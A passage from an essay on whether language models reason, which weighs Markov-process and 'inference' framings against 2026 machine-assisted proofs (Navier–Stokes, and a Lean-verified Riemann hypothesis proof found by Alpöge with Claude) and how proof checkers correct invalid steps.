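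Højer also points out that a language model is a Markov process, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one. The present state is the whole text so far, so this is less limiting than it sounds. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. A program that checks proofs by strict logical rules is also a Markov process, so the description doesn't distinguish systems that reason from systems that don't.

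Højer would rather say that models perform "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from data. If reasoning means drawing conclusions that the starting content supports, much of the disagreement is about words. The remaining question is whether models can make long series of valid steps, and the mathematical results of 2026 are direct evidence on it.

Kelly and colleagues mention two of them: OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. A computer can check both proofs step by step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified Alpöge's proof of the original hypothesis as correct. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found this proof with the company's model, Claude. According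 to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the model can't have recalled the proof. A long series of plausible but unreliable steps couldn't have produced it without correction either. If each of 1,000 steps had a 99% chance of being valid, all of them would be valid in only about one of 23,000 attempts. If a checker rejected each bad step as it came, the same model would need only about 1,010 tries at individual steps. A model can therefore reach a valid proof despite a good deal of invalid reasoning along the way, and the credit belongs partly to the checker and partly to Alpöge.

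But a checker can only verify that a step follows from the premises. Any set of premises allows endless valid steps that are of no use, so something has to choose the useful ones, and in these proofs the model did much of the choosing. That is strong evidence of reasoning in the sense used here, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that models only produce text that resembles reasoning.

It is also evidence of a grasp of some meanings, at least for an inferentialist. Lean accepts a proof only if every term is used as its definition requires, so a model that can find such proofs can use words like "prime" and "zero" in very long chains of inference. Understanding implied meaning is different, because every definition in a Lean proof is explicit, whereas someone who hears "We're close to the golf course" has to work out what the speaker left unsaid.
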